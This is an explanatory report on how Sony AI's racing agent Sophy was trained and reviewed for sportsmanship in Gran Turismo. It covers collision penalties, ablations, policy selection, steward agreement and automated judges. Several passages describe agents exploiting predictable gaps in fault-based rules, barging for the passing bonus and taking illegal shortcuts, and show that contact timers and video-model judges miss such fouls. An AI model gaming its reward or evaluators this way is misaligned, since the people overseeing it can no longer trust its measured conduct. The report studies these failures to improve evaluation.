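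The any-collision penalty is 1 point whenever Sophy touches another car, even if it touches two at once. If the contact flag stays on while the cars lean on each other, the penalty for half a second of contact is 5 points.

The rear-end penalty is the square of the speed difference between the two cars. Sophy loses 25 points if it runs into the car ahead while travelling 5 metres per second faster, and 400 points at 20 metres per second faster. Squared terms like this one occasionally produced penalties so large that they made training unstable, and the team had to limit the size of the updates.

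The extra penalty for unsporting collisions applied only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, where high speeds made it especially hard to train Sophy to avoid collisions. Simply raising the penalty for any collision there had produced a very timid agent. The extra penalty applied when Sophy rear-ended or sideswiped another car on a straight, and when it was in any collision in a curve, unless an opponent had hit Sophy from behind in the curve.

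The table shows the points lost at Sarthe in five incidents, before weighting. In each case the contact lasts for one observation.

| Incident | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophy hits a slower car on a straight at 20 m/s relative speed | 1 | 400 | 1 |
| The car ahead brakes early on a straight and Sophy hits it at 5 m/s | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| An opponent hits Sophy from behind on a straight at 5 m/s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
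| An opponent slightly ahead in a curve turns in on Sophy at 5 m/s | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| Sophy, slightly ahead on a straight, swerves into the car beside it at 5 m/s | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show that the formulas measure blame only roughly. Sophy loses 27 points when another car turns in on it and 2 when it swerves into another car. Despite its name, the rear-end penalty applies to contact with any car further along the track, even by a few centimetres, and not to contact with a car that is level or behind. The event's other two tracks, Dragon Trail Seaside and Lago Maggiore, had no unsporting-collision penalty, so Sophy would have lost only 1 point for the swerve, the penalty for touching another car.

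A following driver can do least to avoid the collision in the second row. Suppose Sophy is 2 metres behind a human who brakes for a corner a third of a second before Sophy does, and each car slows by 15 metres per second every second while braking. When Sophy starts braking, it is going 5 metres per second faster than the human, and it hits the human's car about a quarter of a second later. Sophy loses 25 points for the rear-end hit and 1 for the contact, plus 1 more at Sarthe.

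A steward would usually penalize Sophy here as well. Sophy can avoid the penalty by learning to expect early braking or by leaving more room. A gap of 5 metres would give it another 0.6 seconds to steer around the other car, but it would lose some chances to pass.

### What Sophy gained by passing

Penalties only make sense alongside the rewards they have to outweigh. Sophy's main reward was for progress along the track, but this didn't make it race. Behind a fast opponent, it could collect plenty of reward by following and avoid the risk of a serious crash. So the team added a passing bonus:

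Passing bonus = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · Nearᵢ

Here xᵢ is opponent i's distance ahead of Sophy, in metres, at the previous observation, and xᵢ′ is that distance now. Each is negative when the opponent is behind. Nearᵢ is 1 if the opponent was no more than 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind at either observation, and 0 otherwise.

Sophy gained 2 points for closing from 30 metres behind a car to 28, and lost them if it dropped back. A complete pass, from 40 metres behind to 20 metres in front, earned 60. Because this passing bonus worked in both directions, Sophy could not collect points by repeatedly passing a car and letting it back through. In races against a slightly weaker version of Sophy, agents trained with the bonus averaged a team score of 19.73, compared with 14.88 for agents trained without it.

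The passing bonus could also reward barging, because a rival who spins off the track soon falls behind. Training discounted later rewards, so a point earned ten seconds from now counted for about 35 percent of one earned immediately. The bonus for shoving a rival aside came almost at once, while a penalty much later in the lap would have had far less effect.

The team tuned the weights of all these terms by hand for each track. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the default weights for a later Sony AI agent in Gran Turismo 7. These are not the 2021 weights, but they illustrate the trade-off. The agent gets 1 point for each metre of progress and half a point for each metre gained on a nearby opponent. For a collision, it loses half the square of the difference in velocity.

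With speeds in metres per second, a hit at 5 takes away 12.5 points, the same as losing 12.5 metres of progress, and a hit at 20 takes away 200. A complete pass earns a bonus of 30 points. If the squared-speed penalty were the only one, a collision at less than about 7.7 metres per second would take away fewer points than the agent might gain by completing the pass. A push at 1 metre per second would take away half a point.

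Wurman and colleagues point out that even a small bump at the wrong moment can make an opponent lose control. A penalty based on speed reflects how hard the cars collide, whereas stewards also consider what happens to them afterwards. The flat penalty for any contact partly makes up for this, because it applies to even a gentle push.

Sophy's reward function had no penalty for blocking itself. The passing bonus even encouraged blocking, since Sophy lost points whenever an opponent gained ground. Swerving repeatedly in front of a faster car would break the FIA's guideline on defending, but Sophy would be penalized only if the cars touched. The developers had to rely on the collision penalties to discourage dangerous blocks, and on human reviewers to reject agents that still blocked too much.

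### Why the flat charge no longer made Sophy timid

The final reward function penalized Sophy for every contact, as the first one had, but the agents no longer avoided their opponents. The flat penalty was small, and Sony AI also attributes the change to better training opponents and the agents' greater skill around other cars. A more skilful driver is less likely to collide when it fights for position, so the same penalty deters it less from trying.

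Part of that skill came from better information. The developers first tried a sensor like a simplified lidar, the laser ranging system on many self-driving cars. The game cast up to two dozen rays from Sophy's car and reported the distance to the first opponent each ray met. A car between two rays could go undetected, and the distances did not directly show whether an opponent was slowing down, which a following driver needs to know.

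The researchers then divided the area around Sophy into a grid and recorded the speed, steering angle and position of the nearest opponent in each cell. Sophy could not detect any other car in that cell. A car that moved slightly across the border between two cells could also cause a sudden jump in the neural network's output.

The final version used two lists, one for cars ahead and one for cars behind, each sorted from nearest to farthest. They covered 60 metres ahead, or 75 at Sarthe, and 20 metres behind. The lists represented each car as a point with a precise position, velocity and acceleration, so Sophy had no information about the car's length or about which way it was pointing, which a human can see when a car is alongside.

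To illustrate the result, Sony AI plotted how much future reward Sophy predicted for each combination of steering and throttle at a moment in the October race when Sophy was side by side with an opponent on a straight. When the developers moved the cars closer together, the predictions still favoured driving straight on but fell sharply for steering into the opponent. The early agents had treated any closeness as a danger, whereas in this example Sophy avoided only the action that would cause a collision. The developers chose this single example, so it can't show how often Sophy drove this way.

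### Training without the penalties

Wurman and colleagues tested their choices with ablations, retraining the agent with one ingredient removed or changed. They averaged each result over ten seven-lap races at Sarthe, in which the altered agent drove four cars against four copies of the Sophy that raced in October 2021. The eight finishing places earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, a total of 39, so evenly matched teams would average 19.5. The researchers also kept a rough automatic count of "questionable collisions", contacts that might have drawn a penalty.

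One ablation compared the full set of collision penalties with two reduced versions, one without the any-collision penalty and one with no collision penalties. Sophy became notably more aggressive as penalties were removed, and test drivers and stewards judged both reduced versions much too unsportsmanlike.

The version without the any-collision penalty is the more informative of the two because it comes closest to a controlled test of the fault-based approach that the team had abandoned. It still penalized Sophy for rear-end and unsporting collisions, which are mostly the ones a steward would blame on Sophy. This version too produced agents that human judges found unacceptable.

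Muslimani and colleagues later adjusted the weights in both directions. People familiar with racing ranked recordings of races from most aggressive to most timid, yielding 118 pairwise comparisons. A program then tuned the collision and overtaking weights so that the reward function matched the rankings as closely as possible. The researchers trained new agents with these weights and tested them at Sarthe in 552 cars, with the agents starting last behind 19 built-in AI opponents.

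For the aggressive style, the method reduced the collision weight almost to zero and raised the overtaking weight from 0.5 to 2.7. The agents had significantly more collisions than those with the default weights and left the track more often, but they did not attempt significantly more passes or finish higher. Heavy contact can spin both the car that causes it and the car that is hit. For the timid style, the method raised the collision weight from 0.5 to 2.4 and reduced the overtaking weight to zero. Those agents had fewer collisions, attempted fewer passes and finished lower.

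These results agree with Sony AI's experience in 2021. However, both weights changed at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the collision penalty. The results also suggest that barging gains little against the built-in AI, but this may not hold against faster opponents.

The right balance may depend on who is racing. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gran Turismo agent whose aggressiveness a user can adjust after training. Its reward function includes a penalty region around each opponent, and the agent trains with regions of many sizes. The penalty can discourage the agent from crowding another car even if the two never touch.

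### Training against different opponents

In the second ablation, Sony AI left the penalties unchanged and varied the opponents that Sophy trained against. It trained five agents from scratch against each of three sets of opponents. The first set contained only the game's built-in AI, and the second contained earlier agents that tended to cause accidents. The third set, also used to train the October agent, combined the built-in AI with fairly well-behaved earlier agents. To keep the comparison fair, the developers tested the final policy from each run instead of picking the best one by hand.

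Agents trained on the mixture did best on both measures. Those trained only against the built-in AI had middling team scores and caused many collisions. According to Sony AI, the built-in AI's behaviour doesn't vary enough, so these agents never learned to deal with any other kind of driver. The built-in AI is also relatively slow, so they probably got little practice running side by side with an equally fast rival.

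Wurman and colleagues describe these agents as too aggressive, but the collision count doesn't show whether an agent is aggressive or incompetent. A driver who barges through and one who misjudges where the other car will be can cause the same number of collisions. A heavier penalty might restrain the first driver, while the second needs more varied practice.

The agents that trained against accident-prone opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, whatever they did, so they kept their distance and were uncompetitive. Sony AI compares this to "learned helplessness". The penalty rules were the same as for the successful agents, but the opponents made penalties more likely in every close fight.

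Removing penalties seems to have had a larger effect than changing opponents. Wurman and colleagues plot questionable collisions on a scale that reaches 120 for the penalty ablation and 50 for the opponent ablation.

Many game-playing agents improve by practising against copies of themselves (self-play), but Wurman and colleagues found this inadequate for racing. Copies of Sophy brake at almost the same point for a given corner, so an agent trained only against copies doesn't learn to allow for a human who brakes a fraction of a second earlier. It can follow very closely in training without being penalized, then run into a human driver in a race.

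Self-play can also leave out some situations. If every opponent drives on the right of a long straight, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human who drives on the left can easily foil it. The team therefore set up practice scenarios with the help of a retired Gran Turismo competitor. In some, simple controllers kept the opponents on lines Sophy would not otherwise have encountered.

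The start at Sarthe showed how much copies of Sophy differed from human drivers. The cars set off from a standstill and soon reached a chicane, a tight sequence of bends. Eight copies of Sophy could get through it fairly smoothly, but with human drivers in the field, the start was always chaotic and the cars bumped each other a fair amount. The ablations did not include an agent trained only by self-play, so the evidence against that method comes from observations like this one.

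### What changed for October

In the 111 days between the July event and the October rematch, the team enlarged Sophy's neural networks, improved the training and the set of opponents, and made small changes to the rewards and to the information Sophy received. Any of these changes could have affected Sophy's conduct, but because the team made them together, the October races can't show how much each one contributed.

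For the chaotic start at Sarthe, the developers tried many variations of the reward function before they found an agent that the test drivers accepted and that didn't give up too many places. In the October race, Sophy used this policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. In a friendly rematch straight afterwards, it used the starting policy for the whole distance, and the results were similar. The more cautious policy did not seem to put Sophy at much of a disadvantage, at least in that race.

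The developers also used mistake learning at Sarthe. When Sophy lost control of its car during a test, they saved the situation from shortly before and had Sophy practice from there. This may have improved its etiquette indirectly, because a car that slides out of control can easily hit another.

### Why more exact blame rules led to worse driving

Sophy behaved worse as its developers tried to assign blame more accurately, because of how mistakes in the blame rules affected training.

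Suppose a rule classifies 95 of every 100 recorded collisions correctly but misses the other 5, which are all fouls involving one kind of nudge. The rule works well for reviewing those races. But an agent trained with it is penalized for every other kind of foul and not for this nudge. If nudging gains places, training will make the agent nudge more, and the rule may then miss nearly every foul in the agent's races.

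The harm comes from predictable mistakes. If the rule excused 5 percent of fouls at random, the agent couldn't tell which fouls would go unpunished, and a 50-point penalty would still average 47.5 points per foul. Handwritten rules tend to make the same mistake whenever the same situation arises, and an agent can learn to exploit that.

A fault-based rule is meant to excuse some contacts. Each exception protects Sophy from an unfair penalty, but the agent may learn to cause the kind of contact that the exception excuses. A no-fault penalty is much worse at assigning blame, but it leaves no unpenalized contacts for the agent to exploit.

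A second possible explanation doesn't depend on mistakes in judging fault. In iRacing, no-fault points give drivers a shared incentive to avoid contact, and penalizing only the driver at fault would weaken that incentive even if fault were judged perfectly. Sony AI emphasizes loopholes, but both effects may have contributed, and the ablations cannot separate them.

It is also unclear whether the rejected rules were more exact, though they were more detailed. The team had few labelled collisions to check them against, and the rules may have agreed with stewards less often than the developers hoped. A larger dataset would have helped, but might not have solved the problem. After a year of improvements, Forza's neural network still made enough errors for an agent to find and exploit.

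The evidence comes from one team working on one game. The ablations tested the final penalties but not the handwritten rules that had failed. The agents in those tests raced only against copies of Sophy, so the number of collisions may differ from what human opponents would have experienced.

The count of questionable collisions comes from a rough automatic guess at which contacts deserve a penalty. If that guess had been reliable, the team could have trained Sophy on it directly. The count is safer as a measurement than as a reward, because an agent has no reason to exploit flaws in the count if a low count earns it nothing. The count could still miss kinds of bad driving that its designers did not think of, so it is important that the stewards' and test drivers' objections support the same conclusion without relying on it.

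Sony AI still tried to assign blame for collisions in a later version of Sophy. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about reward functions written by language models, but it also lists the terms of that version's hand-designed reward. One term is meant to apply only when Sophy caused the collision, and its penalty is the square of the difference in velocity. Another is a constant penalty for any collision with another car.

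## Review by stewards and test drivers

Sophy's policy kept changing in small ways after further training had stopped improving it overall. A later version might pass slightly better in a slipstream but handle a chicane slightly worse, so Wurman and colleagues had to choose which version would race against people. They had no reliable automatic measure of sportsmanship, so they left much of the choice to human reviewers.

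### Choosing one policy from thousands

Another team could follow their selection procedure in six steps:

1. Save the policy at regular intervals during training. Sony AI saved thousands.
2. Run each saved policy in one race scenario against other AI agents, and record its lap time, its collisions and how well it kept to the course. Discard a policy if another one is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.
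3. Put the remaining policies through a fixed set of scenarios against the same opponents. Score their speed and their handling of important situations, such as the start and passing in a slipstream, and rank them in a single table.
4. Have a committee study the rankings, plots and videos, and pick a few policies that look both competitive and well behaved.
5. Hold a round-robin tournament in which each pair of these policies meets in several races. Score it like the real event, measure collisions, and have the committee choose the policies most likely to win with few penalties.
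6. Race the finalists against expert human drivers. Sony AI used test drivers at Polyphony Digital, and their subjective reports counted in the final decision.

The second step always keeps the fastest policy, however many cars it hits. Suppose policy A laps the track in 195 seconds and has four collisions, B takes 196 seconds and has one, and C takes 197 seconds and has two. The step removes C because B is faster and has fewer collisions. It keeps A because no other policy is as fast. A team that wanted a minimum standard of conduct would have to add a limit on collisions.

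A policy that had no collisions in one race may be considerate, or it may have been lucky and met no difficult situations. Among thousands of policies, many will be lucky, and the later steps expose some of these by testing the survivors again. Selection can also favour bad driving that the collision metrics miss, although the pressure is much weaker than if the agent trained on those metrics. Watching the videos helps catch such driving.

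The test drivers are the only human opponents in the procedure. A driver beside Sophy can tell when they had to brake or give up their line to avoid being hit, but a collision count omits these near misses. The drivers worked with the game's studio, so they were not independent of the project, but they did reject its agents shortly before the July 2021 event.

### A separate policy for the start at Sarthe

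At the Circuit de la Sarthe, the team had to select one policy for the chaotic start and another for the rest of the race. The first was the cautious policy that test drivers had accepted, and the second was slightly more competitive. The track's final chicane is close to the starting line, so the race began from a standstill and all eight cars reached the first chicane close together.

The test drivers had approved Sophy before the October race, but the Sophy car that started first collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last. It recovered to win. Wurman and colleagues do not say who caused the collision.

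If a team switches policies during a race, reviewers need to judge each policy on the part of the track where it will drive. They also need to watch the switch itself, since the second policy may take over during a fight for position that the first one started.

### The two events of 2021

Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers on 2 July and again on 21 October. Each event had three races between four Sophy cars and four humans, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double.

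| Event | Team score | Sophy's contact record | Humans' record |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Humans 86, Sophy 70 | Two collision infractions and one warning in the whole event | One collision infraction in the whole event |
| October | Sophy 104, humans 52 | Two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe | One penalty and two warnings at Sarthe |

In July, Sophy won two of the three races but lost the event because of its poor result at Sarthe. In October, Sophy cars took the top two places in every race.

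The two penalty records cannot show whether Sophy's conduct improved, because the July figures cover all three races and the October figures cover only Sarthe. Both sides also received several smaller penalties at Sarthe in October for leaving the course, particularly in the final chicane. Sophy had one more penalty than the humans in each record, which could easily be due to chance.

Sony AI quotes Peter Wurman, who led the project, as calling Sophy "the first real AI that we could call a good sport". The penalties support a more modest claim, since stewards did not disqualify Sophy but penalized it about as often as the champions it raced.

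The drivers' published comments add little evidence about conduct. Wurman and colleagues quote five drivers after the July event, and only Takuma Miyazono describes what Sophy was like as a rival, saying he felt "a kind of friendly rivalry". The others talk about its speed and what they could learn from it. Three of them had competed only in the time trial, where they chased a recording of Sophy that could not block them.

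### How often officials agree

A penalty count is only as good as the officials who decide on the penalties. Researchers often measure agreement between officials with kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two stewards agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 80 percent of incidents and would agree on 50 percent by guessing, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement in larger groups, and it can also compare people with an automated judge such as a vision-language model, a program that interprets images or video.

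Björklund, Procter and Swarén (2024), in *Reliability agreement in foul and penalty judgements between officials*, showed 50 video clips to 33 professional officials from Sweden's top ice hockey league. The officials sat apart, could not talk and answered anonymously. Agreement (kappa) was 0.63 on which offence, if any, had occurred, but only 0.35 on the penalty. For some clips, nearly all the officials named the same offence but chose penalties ranging from none to the most severe available.

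Some of this disagreement came from the rulebook. For one clip, Björklund and colleagues thought any of four offences could be correct. Each offence also allows only certain penalties, so an official may decide on the penalty first and then pick an offence that permits it. The clips showed difficult situations, so agreement may be higher on routine ones. However, the officials saw each clip three times without a crowd or a game to manage, which should have made the task easier.

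Rugby has a similar problem. *High tackle headache* reports fair to moderate agreement among referees identifying and assessing high tackles, even though head contact is a safety matter for which the sport's goal is zero tolerance.

Replay speed can also change an official's verdict. Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, asked 88 elite soccer referees to each judge 60 tackles, half in real time and half at a quarter of the speed. The referees punished tackles more severely in slow motion, for example by giving a red card where an expert panel had decided on a yellow. Spitz and colleagues had expected this because slow motion makes a player seem to have more time to act, so the foul looks more deliberate.

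Slow motion did help referees decide whether there had been a foul in an earlier experiment that Spitz and colleagues describe. Stewards could use it to establish which car moved and where the cars touched, then watch the incident in real time to judge how serious the contact was.

### Bias and missed fouls

Officials can also be consistently biased. *Judging the Judges* (2018) reviews evidence that judges in gymnastics and several other sports favour competitors from their own country, and that figure skating judges overrate athletes with a good reputation. *Referee Bias in Professional Football* reports that referees in Norway's top soccer league favoured successful teams when deciding on possible penalties.

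Similar biases could work for or against an artificial driver. A steward who has heard that Sophy is a good sport may excuse a push, while one who expects a machine to be ruthless may see aggression in an ordinary defence. Developers on a selection committee might favour their own agent, as judges favour their compatriots, and Wurman and colleagues do not say who sat on their committee.

Bias may be easier to miss in fouls that officials let go. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) describes research by Mocan and Osborne-Christenson, who found that professional basketball referees favoured players of their own race when they wrongly failed to call a foul, but not when they called one. Wrong calls reduced a referee's chance of working in the playoffs, but missed fouls did not. The evidence on other kinds of bias in the league is mixed, as some studies have found that referees favour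 home teams and others have not.

A penalty count leaves out missed fouls. Harrison-Lord observed in the production room that a partly automated system gives stewards at Gran Turismo's live events a list of incidents to review (*Why Gran Turismo, not F1, leads the way in sim racing competitions*, 2026). Such a list helps a small panel cover a whole race, but the stewards may never look at an incident that is not on it. A review of an agent should therefore include a random sample of unflagged close encounters.

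### Disputed rulings in racing

Figures from Formula 1 seem more reassuring. According to The Race's *The data that busts F1 2025 stewarding myths*, the stewards received 509 incidents and cases in 2025 before the Qatar Grand Prix, investigated 405 and issued 153 penalties. Drivers and the FIA picked out five incidents as controversial, less than 1 percent of the 509.

That percentage measures how many rulings became controversial, not how often stewards would agree if they judged separately. The total also includes matters that require little judgement, such as speeding in the pit lane. Only 17 of the penalties were time penalties for causing a collision. As an example of the inconsistency that drivers complain about, The Race cites Oscar Piastri's ten-second penalty for a collision in Brazil and the stewards' decision at the next race to take no action when Liam Lawson slid into him.

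Gran Turismo's stewards have drawn the same complaints. GTPlanet's *Competitors and Viewers Criticize Stewarding at FIA GT Championship’s Nurburgring World Tour* compares two incidents at a 2019 event. In each, a driver made an error that let a rival come alongside, then continued on the normal line and ran the rival off the road. The stewards gave one driver a five-second penalty and called the other case a racing incident.

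The incidents differed slightly, since the first rival was on the outside and the second on the inside. Under the FIA's current Formula 1 guidelines, a car on the inside needs less overlap to earn room, which would make the lenient ruling harder to explain. But the stewards could see car data that viewers and drivers could not, as GTPlanet acknowledges, so they may have had a good reason for treating the cases differently.

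In October 2026, a similar dispute decided a round of the Gran Turismo World Series in Singapore. Miyazono, who had raced against Sophy five years earlier, defended the inside at the final corner of the last lap. Pol Urra, on quicker tyres, tried to pass on the outside. Harrison-Lord (2026) writes in *Gran Turismo World Series Nations Cup* that Urra was "eased wide and into the wall" and dropped to third. The stewards judged it hard racing, and Miyazono won.

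The words "hard racing" leave several explanations open. The stewards may have thought that Urra was not far enough ahead to have a right to room. They may have thought that he had that right but Miyazono left him just enough room, or that neither driver could have avoided the outcome. If Sophy had been the inside car, its developers would need to know which explanation was correct before using the ruling to train or select another policy.

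The ruling also shows that a driver who squeezes a rival into the wall can have the same penalty count as one who never goes near another car. Reviewers could record hard but acceptable driving separately, so that developers can see how often an agent comes close to a penalty.

### Designing a review panel

A panel can reduce these problems by hiding which car is the agent, using written criteria, voting before discussion and recording its reasons.

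To hide which car is the agent, the organizers can replay incidents with neutral car colours and no names, and mix in incidents between two humans. The drivers' inputs could also reveal the agent. Sophy changes its steering and pedals ten times a second, whereas expert humans use controls that respond 60 times a second and produce much smoother curves. Showing every input at ten readings a second would make the difference less obvious. Afterwards, the organizers can ask the judges to guess which car was the agent. If the judges are right much more often than chance, the agent was not hidden well enough.

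It is harder to hide which opponents are agents from test drivers than from stewards, because test drivers have to race against the agents. A mixed field of agents and unnamed humans would at least stop the drivers from knowing in advance which opponents to distrust.

Written criteria should include separate questions on whether there was a foul, who committed it and how serious it was. The Swedish results suggest that judges will agree less on seriousness than on the other two, and a single overall verdict would hide where they differ. A short list of broad offence types would also avoid disagreements that are only about labels.

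Whoever writes the criteria must also decide whether to judge an agent by what a human could have done. Sophy takes 23 to 30 milliseconds to exchange data with the game and choose an action, but acts only every 100 milliseconds. Wurman and colleagues compare this with an often-quoted reaction time of 200 to 250 milliseconds for professional athletes. Sophy might therefore be able to avoid some collisions that a steward would excuse in a human.

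Sophy also perceives cars behind it as clearly as cars ahead. It never trained against opponents with blind spots, so it had no chance to learn to exploit blind spots or to learn that a human may not know it is there. A panel should decide beforehand whether driving in a human's blind spot counts against the agent.

Stewards in motorcycle racing consider a rider's previous incidents and often hold hearings with the riders, according to MotoGP (2024). An agent may drive quite differently after retraining, even if it keeps the same name, so the panel should link each incident to the exact policy that was driving.

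Judges should vote before they talk. *Judging the Judges* cites research in which gymnastics judges conformed to one another when feedback was open. If three stewards are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. If two of them follow the first to speak, the panel is right 80 percent of the time. The benefit of voting first is usually smaller in practice because real mistakes are rarely fully independent, especially when every judge watches the same misleading camera angle.

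On the expert panel in the slow-motion experiment, two former international referees judged every clip independently and then discussed their disagreements with a senior refereeing official. Organizers who keep the original votes can measure how much the judges agreed and identify disputed incidents, which they couldn't do from the final consensus alone.

The panel should write down the reasons for each verdict. PlanetF1's *FIA data highlights frequency of ‘controversial’ F1 penalties* explains that Formula 1's stewards do this whether or not they give a penalty. A record of which car was entitled to room, and why, is more useful to a developer than the word "aggressive". It also lets outsiders check whether the panel treated similar incidents alike.

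Motorsport UK's *Providing fair play in the virtual world* describes panels that combine experienced stewards with people who know sim racing, where drivers take more risks because crashes have much milder consequences. Someone who judges only real races might consider normal online driving reckless.

Neither Wurman and colleagues nor Sony AI reports whether the Sophy reviewers were blinded, voted independently or recorded their reasons. The event stewards had racing rules to apply, but neither account gives written criteria the committee or test drivers used to decide whether a policy was well behaved. The team may still have used some of these safeguards.

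The omission matters most for the experiments in which the team removed collision penalties. Test drivers and stewards rejected the resulting agents, but Wurman and colleagues do not report how many people judged them, how much they agreed or whether they knew which penalties were missing. The automatic collision counts are, however, consistent with the reviewers' judgment.

### The versions released to players

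Sony AI has since released Sophy to the public in Gran Turismo 7. Version 2.1, released in March 2025, let players set up their own races against it on any of 19 tracks, using well over 500 cars. Sony AI says it trained this version for greater sportsmanship, finesse and temperament, and worked with Polyphony Digital to make its races enjoyable for players of all levels. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid expansion. Polyphony Digital described its driving as the most authentic AI racing behaviour to date.

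Both descriptions come from the companies that make or sell the product. Sony AI's retrospective gives no collision rates, penalty counts or stewards' verdicts for either version and cites no independent tests of their conduct. It mentions automated tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations, but only as a way to meet release deadlines.

The 2021 reviews cannot fill this gap because they covered different policies, which drove only three combinations of car and track, against experts. With 500 cars and 19 tracks, there are up to 9,500 combinations before players change the tyres or tuning, so people could review only a sample. That sample would need to include races against beginners, who may brake far earlier than any champion Sophy faced in 2021.

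## Contact time, cut-offs and video-model judges

Without a steward or test driver, researchers need a substitute that software can apply to every race. Recent work on Gran Turismo relies partly on timers. Car collision time is the total time an agent's car spends touching other cars in a race, and course-out time is the total it spends off the legal racing area. Researchers have also used vision-language models to watch two agents and pick the better one.

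### Choosing an agent by contact time

Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, trained an agent that, much like a driver, receives a small image of the view ahead and readings of its own car's motion. It does not receive its opponents' exact positions, which Sophy gets from the game. In each test race, it started last, behind 19 cars controlled by the built-in AI, and drove four laps.

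The researchers trained the agent three times and picked one saved version each time. They considered only versions with less car collision time than a human champion's worst run. Among these, they chose the one with the largest winning margin, meaning its distance ahead of the best opponent when it finished. This rule doesn't favour timid driving, because an agent that hung back to avoid contact would meet the collision limit but lose on winning margin.

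However, the limit is generous, because it is set by the champion's worst trial while the agent is judged on its average. The champion, Mikail Hizal, drove three trials on each circuit and restarted any in which he spun out. If he were in contact for 1, 2 and 6 seconds in his three trials, his average would be 3 seconds, but an agent that averaged 5 would still qualify. More trials could only loosen the limit, because they can't improve a driver's worst run.

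Lee and colleagues then ran each chosen version through 500 races. They plot the collision times without giving figures, but they report that the agent spent more time in contact than either Hizal or Sophy at the Circuit de la Sarthe. They attribute the excess over Hizal to randomness in the game, since cars that start in identical positions can be far apart after the first corner, where most of the collisions happen. Another possible reason is the generous limit, which allowed more contact than Hizal had in a typical run.

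This comparison also used a different version of Sophy from the one that raced in 2021. Lee and colleagues trained this version only against the built-in AI, and agents trained that way caused many collisions in the 2021 experiments. This Sophy still had less contact at Sarthe than the new agent.

### From a sentence to a reward function

Ma and colleagues used similar timers to test agents whose reward functions a language model had written. They wanted to replace months of expert tuning with one instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They kept it vague on purpose, to avoid building in their own ideas of a good reward function. Their system works in rounds:

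1. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the data available from the game. It outlines the parts of a reward function in English, then writes them as code and gives each part a weight. It produces ten reward functions in this way.
2. A filter keeps the five that best match the preferences collected in earlier rounds.
3. The system trains one agent with each of the five.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares the agents two at a time, and a statistical model turns its ten choices into a ranking.
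5. One of the researchers watches the top agent and comments on its driving. GPT-4o receives the comments and the agent's reward function, and the next round begins.

After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent from scratch for five times as long. They repeated the whole process ten times and compared it with two reduced versions. The simpler one generated one reward function per round, so it needed no filter or video judge, but it kept the human comments. The other replaced the human comments with a language model's description of the agent's driving and kept everything else.

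The full system wrote 200 reward functions, which show how GPT-4o interpreted good sportsmanship. All 200 dealt with collisions, track limits and forward progress, and 59 percent rewarded overtaking without contact. None of the ten most common types of reward was for leaving a rival room or for not blocking. The prompt included an instruction to use as few parts as possible, which may explain some of the omissions. Sophy's human designers had also left out a penalty for blocking.

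### Cut-offs taken from the worst Sophy

Each final agent drove 100 four-lap races in one car on one track, Lake Maggiore, starting last behind 19 built-in AI cars. Ma and colleagues trained five Sophy agents and used the highest car collision time and course-out time among them as cut-offs for conduct. They disqualified any agent that exceeded these cut-offs and gave it last place.

| Version of the system | Agents within the cut-offs | Agents with a better average finish than Sophy |
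|---|---|---|
| Full system with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system without human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Ma and colleagues explain that human experts normally judge the agents intended for release, but the team wanted a systematic test. Earlier racing studies had measured sportsmanship by collision time. The team added course-out time because some agents gained an unfair advantage by taking illegal shortcuts.

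They also acknowledge that the cut-offs favour Sophy, since none of the five Sophy agents could fail. A sixth agent from the same training process would have a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding the worst of those five on each measure by luck alone, so its chance of failing at least one of the two measures is between 17 and 33 percent. Ten new Sophy agents would produce about two or three failures on average. The simpler version's two failures do not exceed that number, but the seven failures without human comments do.

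Those seven failures also raise doubts about the video judge. It chose the best agent in every round of that version, yet most of the final agents had too much contact or spent too long off the track. The simpler version had human comments but no video judge, and eight of its ten agents stayed within the cut-offs. The human comments seem to have improved the agents' conduct more than the video judge did.

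### What the timers miss

Neither timer shows who was at fault. The table gives four invented incidents and what each would add to the agent's totals.

| Incident | Car collision time | Course-out time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent taps a rival, who spins off | 0.1 s | 0 s |
| The agent and a rival lean on each other harmlessly along a straight | 2 s | 0 s |
| The agent squeezes a rival off the track without touching | 0 s | 0 s |
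| A rival shoves the agent off the track | 0.5 s | 3 s |

The agent commits its worst fouls in the first and third incidents, which add almost nothing to its totals. It does worst on course-out time when it is the victim. A better measure of squeezing would be how long rivals spend off the track just after an encounter with the agent, although someone would still have to check whether the agent forced them off.

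Other researchers have tried to improve on plain contact time. Muslimani and colleagues count a collision only if the agent's car is moving towards the other car faster than a set speed. This excludes gentle leaning and many cases in which another car hits the agent. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, assigns fault with a table of rules. A car that drives into a stationary car or one ahead is at fault, while a car hit from behind is at fault only if it was changing lanes. In a race, an agent that braked sharply to make the car behind hit it would not be at fault under these rules.

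The tests also gave agents little opportunity to block, because an agent that starts last against slower cars seldom has to defend its position. Even if it did block, neither timer would register it unless the cars touched or the agent left the track.

Ma and colleagues ran 100 races because the built-in AI behaves differently from race to race, then kept only the middle half, ranked by performance. Lee and colleagues also focused on the middle half of their results. This gives a stable picture of typical pace, but it can hide an agent's worst conduct, because barging tends to produce unusually good or bad results.

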